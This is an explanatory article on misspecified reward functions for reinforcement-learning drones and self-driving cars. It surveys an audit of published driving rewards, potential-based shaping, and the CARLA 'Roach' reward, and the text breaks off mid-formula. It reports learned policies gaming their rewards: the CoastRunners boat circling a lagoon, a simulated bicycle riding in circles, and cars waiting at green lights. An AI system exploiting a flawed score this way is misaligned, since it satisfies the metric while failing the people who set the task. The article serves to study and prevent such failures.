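# Misspecified rewards in drones and self-driving vehicles, and the expert knowledge needed to design them

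## How a reward tells a vehicle what to do

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. Engineers use it to train cars to drive and drones to fly, mostly in simulation. The score comes from a reward function, a formula that gives the vehicle a number at each moment for what it has just done. People usually write this formula by hand, and training pushes the vehicle towards whatever scores highly, whether or not they intended it. If the formula omits something important or rewards the wrong thing, the vehicle can score very well and still drive or fly badly.

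### States, actions and returns

Several times a second, a program learning to drive a car receives a description of the situation, called the state, which includes the car's position and speed, the lane ahead and the vehicles nearby. The program responds with an action, which is a steering angle and a pressure on the accelerator or brake. It then receives a new state and a reward. For a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, the state includes position, tilt and velocity, and the action can be as basic as four rotor speeds. The rule that turns states into actions is called the policy. It is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts it.

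Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write the reward as R(s, a, s′), because it can depend on the state s, the action a and the next state s′. The sum of the rewards over a whole drive is the return, G = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), and the learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest average return. Control engineers minimise a cost function, which is the reward multiplied by −1, so the difficulties of writing a reward predate reinforcement learning and also arise outside it.

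Many algorithms also discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that lies k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a drone that provides wireless service to a dense crowd while its battery runs low. Staying earns reward now, but leaving to recharge earns more in the long run. The better choice can depend on γ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying earns 10 points a minute for five minutes, after which the battery dies, and that recharging earns nothing for ten minutes and then 10 points a minute for fifty. With γ = 0.99 per minute, recharging is worth about 357 points and staying about 49. With γ = 0.9, recharging is worth about 35 and staying about 41, so the best policy is to stay until the battery dies. Knox and colleagues leave discounting out when they judge a driving reward, since a drive has an end and its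 rewards can be added up. Nearly all the driving research they examined does use discounting, because it helps neural networks to learn.

Learning this way takes many attempts, and the early ones are terrible. A real drone cannot crash thousands of times while it learns to hover, and *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) states that learning to drive takes far more experience than anyone could safely collect on real roads. Simulators supply that experience instead. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports that modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once and faster than real time. *Learning to Fly in Seconds* (2023) describes a quadrotor controller that trained for 18 seconds on a consumer laptop and then flew a real, palm-sized drone. The driving simulator Gigaflow is fast because it represents traffic as simple objects instead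 of camera images, and its developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. This much practice produces competent policies, but it also gives training many chances to find any behaviour that the reward function scores too highly.

### The written reward and the true objective

What the people concerned want from a vehicle is the true objective. It may exist only in their heads. The formula in the code is a proxy reward, which stands in for it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give a precise account of when the stand-in fails. Let r be the true reward and r̂ the written one, and let J_r(π) be the average return of policy π when r does the scoring. The written reward is misspecified if

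J_r(best policy for r̂) < J_r(best policy for r).

A reward formula is misspecified if a policy trained perfectly on it achieves less of what people wanted than was possible. The formula can give the wrong value to nearly every state without being misspecified, as long as its best policy is also the best by the standard of what people wanted. The definition also depends on the environment, so a reward that works on an empty motorway may be misspecified in a town.

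Reward hacking is the resulting behaviour, which earns a high proxy reward but performs poorly by the true objective. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it implies the learner is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed formula. Their complaint is fair, but the term is still in common use.

The best-known example is a program that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players score by hitting targets along the course and get nothing directly for making progress round it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the boat instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its turns to reach them just as they reappeared. It scored on average 20 per cent more than human players,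 despite repeatedly catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way. The researchers had used the game's own scoring rule, which worked well for human players because they already knew that they were supposed to finish the race.

### Paying for progress

A cautious designer might reward only the outcome, giving 100 points for a safe arrival and nothing otherwise. This reward is close to the true objective but very hard to learn from. A car that steers at random almost never arrives, so almost all early attempts score zero and the algorithm has no basis for ranking those attempts. When a drive does succeed, the reward comes only at the end, and the algorithm has to work out which of thousands of small decisions contributed to it. Knox and colleagues think this delay is much of the reason designers are tempted to add reward shaping, which is extra reward for behaviour that seems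 to lead towards the outcome, such as getting closer to the destination. They worry that shaping can visibly speed up learning while invisibly lowering the best result that learning can reach.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a learner to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The learner rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and the researchers recognised that their reward formula was rewarding it for doing so.

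Suppose the goal is 500 metres away, and the bicycle earns 1 point for each metre it moves closer, loses nothing for moving away, and earns 100 points for arriving. Riding straight there earns 600 points and ends the episode. If the bicycle instead circles the start at a radius of 20 metres, its distance from the goal varies between 480 and 520 metres, so it earns 40 points per lap on the way in and loses none on the way out. Sixteen laps, or about two kilometres of riding, earn 640 points. Without discounting or a tight time limit, the bicycle can therefore earn more by circling than by riding to the goal.

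A penalty for wasted time does not necessarily help. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a smaller version in which every step loses 1 point and every step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. A step forward then scores +2 and a step back scores −1, so stepping forward and back gains 1 point without any progress towards the goal.

The repair came a year after the bicycle. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which additions to a reward are guaranteed to leave the best policies as they were. Their answer starts with a potential, a function Φ that assigns a number to each state. The designer then adds

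F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step. For the bicycle, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal in metres, and set γ = 1. A metre nearer still earns 1 point, but a metre further off now costs 1. A lap brings in 40 points and gives back 40, for a total of zero. Every route that reaches the goal collects exactly 500 points of shaping, however much it winds, so shaping no longer gives any reason to dawdle.

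With γ below 1, the shaping terms over a single lap do not cancel exactly, but the result still holds. Over n steps, each discounted shaping term cancels part of the next, and their sum is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). As n grows, the first part approaches zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the vehicle started. Klassen's slides prove the result slightly differently, by showing that shaping changes the long-run value of every action in a state s by the same amount, −Φ(s), and so does not change which action is best.

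Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of addition may change the best policy in some task unless the designer knows more about how that task works. Rescaling the whole reward by a positive factor is still safe. The guarantee also requires the potential to be zero once an episode is over, however it ended. If a crash 300 metres short of the goal keeps its potential of −300, the total shaping depends on where the crash happened, and the guarantee no longer holds.

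The theorem guarantees that adding a potential won't change which behavior is optimal, even when the original reward is a bad one. If a designer added a potential to the CoastRunners score, staying in the lagoon would still be the best strategy. The method also hasn't become standard in practice. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most studies of it have used grid-worlds and other small systems, while robotics has relied mainly on ordinary shaping, which has no such guarantee.

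### Bad reward, bad learning or bad simulator

A trained vehicle can behave badly even with a good reward. Knox and colleagues suggest a way to check whether the reward is at fault before rewriting it, which needs no further training. The check compares the return of a drive that contains the unwanted behaviour with the return of the same drive, altered as little as possible to remove that behaviour. If the worse drive has the higher return, the reward is probably to blame. The circling bicycle's reward fails this check, because the ride with circling earns 640 points and the ride without it earns 600.

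If the better drive scores higher and the vehicle still does not drive that way, the problem is in the learning. Training may have been too short, or the vehicle may never have tried the good behaviour. Bista recommends checking whether a random policy ever earns any reward, whether a hand-scripted expert can solve the task, and whether the reward comes too late for the discount factor γ, which has an effective reach of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. For a car that makes ten decisions a second with γ = 0.99, that reach is ten seconds. An arrival bonus received after five minutes is discounted to less than a trillionth of its original value.

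The simulator can also be wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that simulators rarely model batteries, whose voltage drops under load, so a policy may depend on motor power that the real machine cannot deliver. Policies can also do very well in simulation by exploiting errors in its physics. The same survey defines a performance gap as the difference between a policy's return in simulation and its return in the real world, using the same reward function for both. A large gap is a sign of problems with the simulator, but the gap cannot reveal a misspecified reward, because a bicycle that circles in simulation and earns the same return by circling in a real car park has no performance gap.

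*Physical AI* (2026) separates a dynamics gap, where simulated motion differs from real motion, from an objective gap, where success in simulation would not count as success in reality. Its example of an objective gap is a robot that gets credit for pushing a part to the right depth even though the part would not hold in a real fixture. Engineers can find a dynamics gap by replaying the same commands in simulation and on hardware. To find an objective gap, they have to check supposed successes against physical outcomes. The fixes also differ, because a better physics model does not correct a faulty definition of success.

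These categories overlap. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) notes that mismatches in sensing or motion can lead to errors in the reward. For example, a penalty for hard landings would be inaccurate if it relied on a poor model of contact with the ground. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues count exploiting a bug in the environment as reward hacking, while others would call it a simulator fault.

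### Knowing the task and knowing rewards

Anyone who can ride a bicycle knows that circling the start won't get them to a goal, but it takes a different kind of knowledge to see that a reward of "1 point per metre nearer" can encourage circling. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the usual remedy, trial-and-error reward design, in which someone writes a reward, trains a policy, watches what it does and edits the formula. They conjecture that this is slow and depends on expertise in reinforcement learning that many domain experts, such as pilots or traffic engineers, do not have.

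Specialists in reinforcement learning have the opposite gap in their knowledge. Knox and colleagues list what a driving reward might have to measure: progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on pedestrians, other drivers and the wider public. Someone must decide how much of one is worth giving up for another, and skill with learning algorithms is not enough to make that decision. Some methods are meant to capture such judgements without anyone having to write a formula. Inverse reinforcement learning works out a reward from expert demonstrations, and preference learning fits one to people's choices between pairs of drives.

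When experts do help to write the formula, much of what they know is hard to include safely. Knox and colleagues cite the standard textbooks' advice that a reward should measure outcomes and leave out how to achieve them. But a driving instructor's knowledge is largely about how to drive, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, leaving a gap and slowing down before a bend. Adding any of these rules directly to the reward is shaping, with the same risks as in the bicycle example. Some of this knowledge can go more safely into the potential function, because Φ works best as an estimate of how promising a situation is, and experienced drivers and pilots make such estimates all the time. Klassen's slides give an example on a small grid where a move succeeds 80 per cent of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 gives a rough estimate of the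 number of moves still needed, and the potential is minus that estimate. Choosing this potential requires knowing how often moves succeed.

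## An audit of published rewards for self-driving cars

A flaw in a driving reward may not show until the car meets a situation its designers never tried, so Knox and colleagues looked for flaws in the reward formulas. They collected every publication on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars that they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, plus several from respected autonomous-driving venues, for a total of 19. They chose 10 for closer study, arbitrarily by their own account, and wrote to the authors for details that the papers omitted.

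### Why driving is hard to score

Knox and colleagues begin with four difficulties. A designer has to combine many attributes into a single number, and the long wait for a drive's outcome makes shaping tempting. Driving also has many stakeholders, including passengers, taxi companies, regulators, cyclists and people who live beside the road, who want different things. The weight each group deserves can change between regions, or for the same car in different circumstances. One formula may not be enough unless it takes the context as an input.

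The researchers also found no method for measuring how well a finished reward formula matches what stakeholders want, and no written account of how designers usually judge this. Anecdotally, designers judge a formula by how a policy trained on it drives.

The researchers propose eight sanity checks, which partly make up for the missing method. Four of them identify definite faults: shaping without a guarantee of safety, ranking drives differently from people, accepting too much risk, and rewarding a loophole that the policy can learn. The other four are warnings: an outcome missing from the formula, an outcome counted twice, a reward tuned by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the learning problem in the paper.

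### Rewarding a style of driving

Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications used reward shaping. Two more were arguable, including one that rewarded keeping to the right-hand lane, which is etiquette in some US states and law in others. The remaining four did not use shaping.

The shaped rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, overtake, keep away from other vehicles or steer straight, and one penalised having the turn signal on. These habits are usually reasonable, but they have obvious exceptions. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room.

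Other reward terms can also discourage safe driving. A penalty for fuel use, for example, discourages a car from accelerating out of danger. Knox and colleagues answer that people actually want to save fuel, so with the right weights the reward favours using more of it whenever avoiding a collision is worth more. By contrast, nobody wants a centred car for its own sake, so a policy that gives up something valuable to stay centred has done worse.

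Eight of the 10 papers in the detailed study used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed a guarantee like that of potential-based shaping. Two acknowledged that they were shaping, and only one, about a racing game, discussed the harm. That paper reported that its cars did not take the best line, partly because the reward led them to always try to stay in the middle of the track. Most of the eight also judged their policies by measures other than return, so when collisions are frequent, a reader cannot easily tell whether the reward or the learning caused them.

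### A crash compared with a parked car

People find it hard to score drives consistently, but they can often say which of two is better. Knox and colleagues therefore compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They assumed that any suitable group of stakeholders would prefer the parked car to a guaranteed crash. A reward that gives the crash a higher return conflicts with this very basic preference.

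In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox calls this kind of comparison the most powerful method he knows for finding a misaligned reward. In his example, a car earns 1 point for each of four steps of progress, then crashes and loses 1 point. Its total is 3, while the parked car has 0, so the reward wrongly ranks crashing above staying parked.

The calculation was possible for nine of the 10 rewards, but not for the tenth, because collisions appeared to be impossible in that paper's task. The table gives the estimated returns, including those for a safe arrival.

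| Simulated task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Turning at a junction (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town streets, first CARLA paper (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town streets, with imitation learning (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Motorway (2019) | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
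| Town streets, with a motion planner (2020) | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Town streets, from camera images (2020) | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Racing video game (2018) | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

Only the crowd and junction rewards put the parked car above the crash. The other seven put the crash above the parked car.

The reward in the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, now a widely used open-source driving simulator, gave the car 1 point per metre of progress. As Knox and colleagues reconstruct it, the car lost only 0.00002 points for total collision damage, which it could earn back by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre. It lost 2 points for swerving fully into the other lane. The imitation-learning reward had a much larger collision penalty, 100 points for hitting a pedestrian, but ten times a second it also added the car's speed in kilometres per hour, so a car doing 60 km/h gained 100 points in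 less than a fifth of a second. The motion-planner reward deducted 50 points for a crash and 50 for running out of time, and a parked car also lost points throughout for being below its target speed.

Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards should not apply to the racing game. Six of the other eight rewards still fail.

The returns are estimates. The researchers often had to assume a trip length, usually 1 km, and they assumed near-ideal driving until the crash. They also left out discounting. These choices affect the numbers, but most of the margins are so wide that the ranking would be hard to reverse.

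### How many crashes a reward allows

Ranking a certain crash below staying parked is a minimal requirement for a reward function. Real drivers face a small chance of crashing on every trip, and the reward function also determines how large that chance can be before staying at home scores better than driving.

Suppose a reward pays 1 point per kilometre on a 10 km trip and deducts C points for a crash, which ends the trip. Parking earns 0, arriving earns 10 and crashing halfway earns 5 − C. If C is less than 5, the crash scores higher than the parked car. If C is greater than 5, the ranking is correct, and there is some probability p of arriving safely at which driving and parking have the same average return:

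0 = p × 10 + (1 − p) × (5 − C)

Knox and colleagues call p the indifference point. Rearranging gives p/(1 − p) = (C − 5)/10, which is the number of safe trips for each crash. Each safe trip covers 10 km and the failed one covers 5 km, so the distance driven per crash is

10 × (C − 5)/10 + 5 = C kilometres.

Whether driving scores higher than parking doesn't depend on the length of the trip or where the car crashes. Over many trips, the car gains one point per kilometre and loses C points per crash, so driving scores higher if the car averages more than C kilometres between crashes. With a penalty of 50, driving still scores higher even if the car crashes every 51 km.

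For comparison, Knox and colleagues used US figures for crashes that drivers reported to the police. They estimated the rate for drunk 16–17-year-olds by multiplying the sober rate for that age by 37, the increase in risk that another study had found at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more. Their results imply that the drunk teenager crashes roughly once every 2,000 km and the sober one once every 75,000 km. For the 10-point trip in the example above, C would have to be about 2,000 to hold the car to the drunk teenager's standard and about 75,000 to hold it to the sober one's.

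None of the nine rewards reached even the drunk teenager's standard. The junction reward charged 10 points for a crash, paid 1 for getting across and deducted 0.01 at every step. It broke even at one crash every 0.11 km. The crowd reward was the strictest. Its crash penalty was 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second, so a crash at the typical speed of 1.35 m/s cost about 2,326 points. Driving and parking came out equal when the car arrived safely on 96 per cent of trips, which sounds respectable until one notices that each trip was only 40 metres long. That makes 25 safe trips for each crash, or one crash every 1.02 km, about 2,000 times the drunk teenager's rate. (The paper's appendix prints the crash return as −515.71, which omits the v² term, but its final figure agrees with the full formula.)

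The human rates are rough, and police reports miss many minor bumps, but no plausible correction closes a gap of 2,000 times.

A car trained on one of these rewards will not necessarily crash that often. All nine score arriving safely above crashing, so a policy that can always arrive safely gains nothing by crashing. By the definition in the previous section, such a reward might not be misspecified. The low penalty matters when taking a risk gains something. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pulling into a tight gap in traffic saves time worth 1 point and causes a crash once in 100 attempts. With C at 50, crashes lose an average of at most 0.6 points per attempt, including lost progress, so the best policy takes the gap. With C at 2,000, they lose at least 20 points per attempt, so the best policy waits.

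### The car that never moves

Large crash penalties can hinder learning in practice. An untrained policy crashes constantly, so if the penalty is large enough, staying still earns more reward than driving. The learning algorithm may then settle on staying still and never collect the experience it needs to improve.

Later work gives this some support. *DriveMind* (2025) describes comparison systems that received −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Those trained with one common learning algorithm ended up barely moving. A penalty of any size would have this effect, because the reward gave no credit for moving. Another comparison system in the same paper is more relevant, because it was rewarded for driving forward but received its heaviest penalty for collisions. It drove comfortably but was often too cautious.

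Knox and colleagues accept that a car can get stuck in this way, but they do not think the reward should be permanently lenient. The penalty at which parking becomes better than driving depends on how well the car currently drives. In the example above, a beginner that crashes every kilometre scores better by parking once C exceeds 1, while a policy that averages 100 km between crashes still scores better by driving when the penalty is almost 100. They suggest choosing a true penalty suitable for real roads, starting training with a much smaller one, and raising it to the true value as the driving improves, so that the leniency is only a temporary form of shaping. Another option is to start with a policy that can already drive. They left it to later research to show that such methods work.

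*CORAL* (2026), a system for simulated town driving, similarly changes the weights in its reward from one training stage to the next, and it begins phasing in a penalty for red-light violations in the second stage. But its bonus for arriving also grows at each stage, so the balance between arriving and crashing does not necessarily shift towards caution.

Writing a large penalty into the formula may not be enough either. Some learning algorithms clip rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. Knox's slides give the example of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving. If the algorithm clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the collision penalty shrinks to −1, the same size as the reward for arriving.

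### Loopholes, omissions and trial and error

The audit found no loopholes as spectacular as the CoastRunners lagoon. Knox and colleagues suspect that the designers had already noticed any such behaviour and adjusted the reward to stop it. They give the racing cars that stayed in the middle of the track as an example of a subtler loophole, which limits performance without ruining it.

The check for missing attributes is needed because a reward function does not account for outcomes it leaves out. A formula that rewards progress but has no term for the passengers can produce violent acceleration and braking. A reward function can also count an outcome twice. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair bills, both include damage to the car. The designer could split the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other property, and repairs to the car, then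 remove the repairs because the other term already covers them.

Knox and colleagues also asked how the rewards were designed. They received answers about eight papers, all describing a process of trial and error that started from a weighted sum of terms. Knox reports the same practice in slides covering a wider survey of practitioners.

Tuning a reward by trial and error can fit it too closely to the conditions of the trials. Weights that worked with one learning algorithm and one length of training may produce different behavior under other conditions. Designers probably also train for longer once they have settled on a reward, and longer training can expose flaws that the short trials missed. If they then compare several algorithms, the one they used for tuning has an unfair advantage. Knox and colleagues approve of trial and error for designing a separate shaping reward, and for revising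 the true reward when watching the car has changed the designer's mind about what good driving is.

Only one of the 10 papers fully described its reward, its discount factor, the length of its time steps and the conditions that ended a drive. The researchers suspect that papers with such omissions are more likely to have carelessly designed rewards, but they did not test this.

### Defining progress, lawfulness and comfort

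Having criticised other people's formulas, Knox and colleagues tried to write some terms of their own. They do not claim to have succeeded.

The obvious measure of progress is the fraction of the route completed at each step, which adds up to 1 over a full trip, but it can give the same score to services of very different value. If one taxi service always drops its passengers halfway and another cancels half its trips but completes the rest, both average half a route per trip. The researchers would much rather use the second. They suggest measuring what being dropped at a given place is worth to the passenger, which depends on things the car is unlikely to know. For example, someone going to a chemist for urgent medicine loses much more from a failed trip than someone going there for a snack.

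A reward function could account for lawfulness by deducting the penalty for each offence. Those penalties include fines, hours spent dealing with police and courts, and possibly time in prison, and there is no obvious way to convert them to a common unit. They also leave out the harm to everyone else, and adding that harm risks counting a collision twice. Designers would also have to encode the traffic laws of every region.

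Passenger comfort is also hard to define. Braking late can frighten a passenger even if the driver saw the hazard all along. Asking passengers to rate each trip would capture some of this discomfort, but people report their own experience unreliably and may tire of being asked. Whether they use the service again might be better evidence.

Measures from outside reinforcement learning do not solve the problem. California requires companies to report miles per disengagement. A disengagement occurs when the autonomous mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. The figure does not account for how difficult the roads were or how bad the outcome would have been. A nervous safety driver who intervenes early can lower the figure while preventing collisions.

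Even good reward terms have to be combined, and Knox and colleagues propose doing so in money. The reward would be the expected change in net profit across all stakeholders, and the terms would need no weights because they would all be in the same currency. They were surprised by how much of the pricing already exists. US government agencies use a value of statistical life, based on what people will pay for small reductions in the risk of death, and the Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million. If each kilometre of driving were worth a net $1, an invented figure, and deaths were the only harm, driving would break even at one death every 11.6 million km.

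*Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) priced the reward for a simulated lorry in euros. The revenue for arriving was about €2.78, which covers €0.93 of electricity and €1.39 of the driver's time for an ideal trip of 2.2 km, plus a 20 per cent profit. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) uses similar terms and prices a collision at the owner's own-risk payment, the part of an insurance claim that the owner has to cover. This price includes the haulier's cost but leaves out what the insurer pays and any losses to people in the other vehicle. Using one currency removes the need for weights between terms, but the designer still has to choose whose losses to count.

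### Driving rewards since the audit

Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found many of the same weaknesses. Most of the rewards they reviewed added their terms together. Many gave every collision the same penalty, whether it was a light bump or hitting a pedestrian at speed. Nine publications left out comfort, the rewards consistently omitted economic costs, and none adapted to the driving context. The review is only limited evidence about whether practice had improved, because it includes at least five of the 10 papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely.

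The sizes of the terms in a plain sum act as weights, so Abouelazm and colleagues go too far when they say that such a sum gives safety the same weight as progress. The junction reward is a plain sum, and its crash penalty is ten times its reward for arriving. Their more useful point is that a crash penalty means little by itself. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) suggests a penalty of about 3,000 points, which is far larger than most, but whether it is strict depends on how many points the car can earn between crashes.

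Abouelazm and colleagues recommend replacing weights with a rulebook, which ranks driving rules by priority and favours the action that least violates the important ones. This would stop a large amount of comfort from outweighing a collision, but it would not settle how much risk to accept. They note that risk rises as soon as a parked car moves, so a rule that put avoiding any risk of collision above all progress would keep the car parked. They also find the eight sanity checks difficult to apply by hand because driving is so complex. This is true of the loophole check, but comparing a crash with a parked car takes a few lines of arithmetic.

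Published rewards still use shaping. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, examined about 100 papers that use CARLA and found that the most common reward terms included penalties for leaving the centre of the lane, collision penalties and speed control. They list lane-centring as a safety term, whereas Knox and colleagues would call it shaping. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) has separate hand-set weights for lane position, heading, idling and several kinds of abrupt control. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also scores a car's heading and its distance from the lane centre.

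Some recent rewards would also do badly on the crash comparison. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a car receives 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for each collision. If a collision ended the drive, three arrivals would offset four crashes. But the car can continue after a collision, so it can hit another vehicle, reach its goal and finish with 0.25 points, more than a parked car gets. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) awards 25 points for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or leaving the road. Counting only these final rewards, three arrivals offset hitting five pedestrians or cyclists. Safe reinforcement learning often adds a separate limit on risk, which can rule out behaviour that the reward alone would allow.

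Low penalties can also be deliberate. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* gives each simulated driver a random collision weight between 0 and 1 to vary driving styles. The penalty for a collision at 10 m/s is at most 2 points, equal to the reward for eight waypoints. The policy takes these weights as inputs, so a user can select cautious driving after training. The reward follows the design of Gigaflow, a simulator whose developers reported millions of simulated kilometres between incidents. A reward with small crash penalties can therefore still produce careful driving when the policy has had enough practice to avoid crashing.

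The most recent example, *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), scores driving in blocks of 3.2 seconds. It multiplies progress by factors for lane alignment, speed, comfort and time to collision, so bad driving shrinks the reward for progress, and the car cannot make up for it by earning points elsewhere. A collision replaces the return for the whole block with −5 and removes any credit for what might have followed. This addresses part of the complaint about simply adding terms together. But the −5 is the same whatever the car hits, and it also applies if the car strays more than half a metre outside the drivable area.

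There has been more progress on the missing method for judging a reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, with Knox among the authors, turned the comparison of drives into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person says which drive in each pair is better, and the score measures how often the reward's returns agree. Without ties, it is

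(P − Q) / (P + Q),

where P is the number of pairs on which they agree and Q the number on which they disagree. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 complete disagreement. Suppose a person ranks arriving above parking and parking above crashing. A reward that puts the crash above the parked car gets two pairs right and one wrong, so it scores 0.33. The score counts every pair equally, so this mistake costs no more than a trivial one would.

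The comparison can also include gambles. In the paper's example, arriving is worth 10, parking 0 and crashing −50, which ranks the three outcomes correctly. But a 90 per cent chance of arriving with a 10 per cent chance of crashing averages 4, so the reward ranks that gamble above parking. If someone would refuse to travel at those odds, the reward conflicts with their preferences, and comparing the three outcomes alone would not reveal this fault.

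In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 reinforcement learning practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers acted as the domain expert and chose the better landing in 148 pairs of clips. Six practitioners saw the alignment score as they worked, and policies trained on their rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time. Policies from the five who saw only the returns did so 20 per cent of the time. With groups this small, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Tuning remained slow even with the score. Practitioners who had it changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those who did not.

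## A town-driving reward that paid cars to wait at green lights

Some policies trained on a popular reward for town driving in the CARLA simulator learned to stay stopped at green lights. The best policy under this reward was sensible, but a policy early in training could earn reward more easily another way. Comparing the reward for a drive that ends in a crash with the reward for staying parked can miss this kind of fault, because that test looks at whole drives.

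Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021) wrote the reward for a policy called Roach ("RL coach") in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*. Roach drives from an overhead map on which the simulator marks every vehicle, pedestrian and traffic light. A second policy that had only a camera then learned to imitate Roach's driving.

### A target for every moment

Ten times a second, Roach's reward adds up four terms:

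- **Speed:** 1 − |s − s*|/6, where s is the car's speed in metres per second and s* is a target speed.
- **Position:** −0.5 for each metre between the car and the centre line of its route.
- **Heading:** −1 for each radian (about 57 degrees) between the car's direction and the route's.
- **Steering:** −0.1 if the steering has changed noticeably since the previous step.

A collision, a red-light violation or a stop-sign violation ends the episode and subtracts 1 + s points, so faster crashes lose more points. The episode also ends, with a 1-point penalty, if the car strays more than 3.5 metres from the route or moves slower than 0.1 m/s for more than 90 seconds.

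Hand-written rules set the target speed, which is 6 m/s (about 22 km/h) on a clear road. When a detector finds a hazard ahead, the target falls towards zero as the car gets closer. The detector comes from CARLA's built-in autopilot, and its hazards include red lights, vehicles and pedestrians. Zhang and colleagues took the idea of a target speed from *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (2019). Knox and colleagues audited that earlier reward and called it "somewhat supervisory" because it prescribes a speed for each situation.

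This gives a beginner useful feedback at every step, but the policy also learns the mistakes in the rules. Zhang and colleagues reported that Roach slowed down on motorways for vehicles in neighbouring lanes, because the detector had counted them as obstacles. Roach also tended to collide after right turns, where the detector's narrow field missed vehicles and pedestrians to the right. The researchers suggested using a better detector or a less artificial reward.

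### Why waiting scored well

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained Roach on a newer version of CARLA's driving test. After about 2 million time steps of experience, the policy stopped at a green light and stayed there.

At a red light, the target speed is 0, so a stationary car earns 1 − 0/6 = 1, as much as a car driving at the target speed of 6 m/s on a clear road. When the light turns green, the target rises to 6 m/s and the stationary car earns 1 − 6/6 = 0. But CARLA's lights are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so the stationary car soon earns the full speed reward again. A car stopped straight in its lane also gets no position, heading or steering penalties and has little risk of a crash.

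Suppose, with invented timings, that a light is green for 5 seconds and red for 30. A car that waits through both earns 0 points per step for the 50 green steps and 1 per step for the 300 red steps, or 300 in total. A perfect driver who sets off on green earns 350 in the same time. A beginner might drive at 5 m/s, half a metre off centre, and jerk the steering at every step. It would earn 0.83 points per step for speed, minus 0.25 for position and 0.10 for steering. That leaves 0.48 per step, or about 169 in total, even if it never crashed. Discounting does not change the order. With Roach's discount factor of 0.99 per step, the perfect drive is worth about 97 points, waiting 58 and the beginner's drive 47.

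A policy that could drive perfectly would therefore earn more reward by going, but a beginner earns more by waiting, and it gets no practice at driving while it waits. When the car reaches its destination in Roach, the simulator picks a new one and the episode continues. The car gets no bonus for arriving, so it doesn't miss one by staying at the light. The 90-second rule limits the waiting, but in this example the car could sit through three greens before the rule applied, and briefly rolling forward would restart the clock.

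In many training runs, the policy eventually stopped waiting at green lights. But Jaeger and colleagues show a fully trained policy slowing from 4 to 3 m/s as it approaches a green light, then speeding up after passing it. They presume that slowing down improves its chance of catching the next red. The slowing could also be ordinary caution at a junction.

### Rewarding only the route completed

Jaeger and colleagues replaced Roach's sum with a different formula:

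r = RC × ∏p − T

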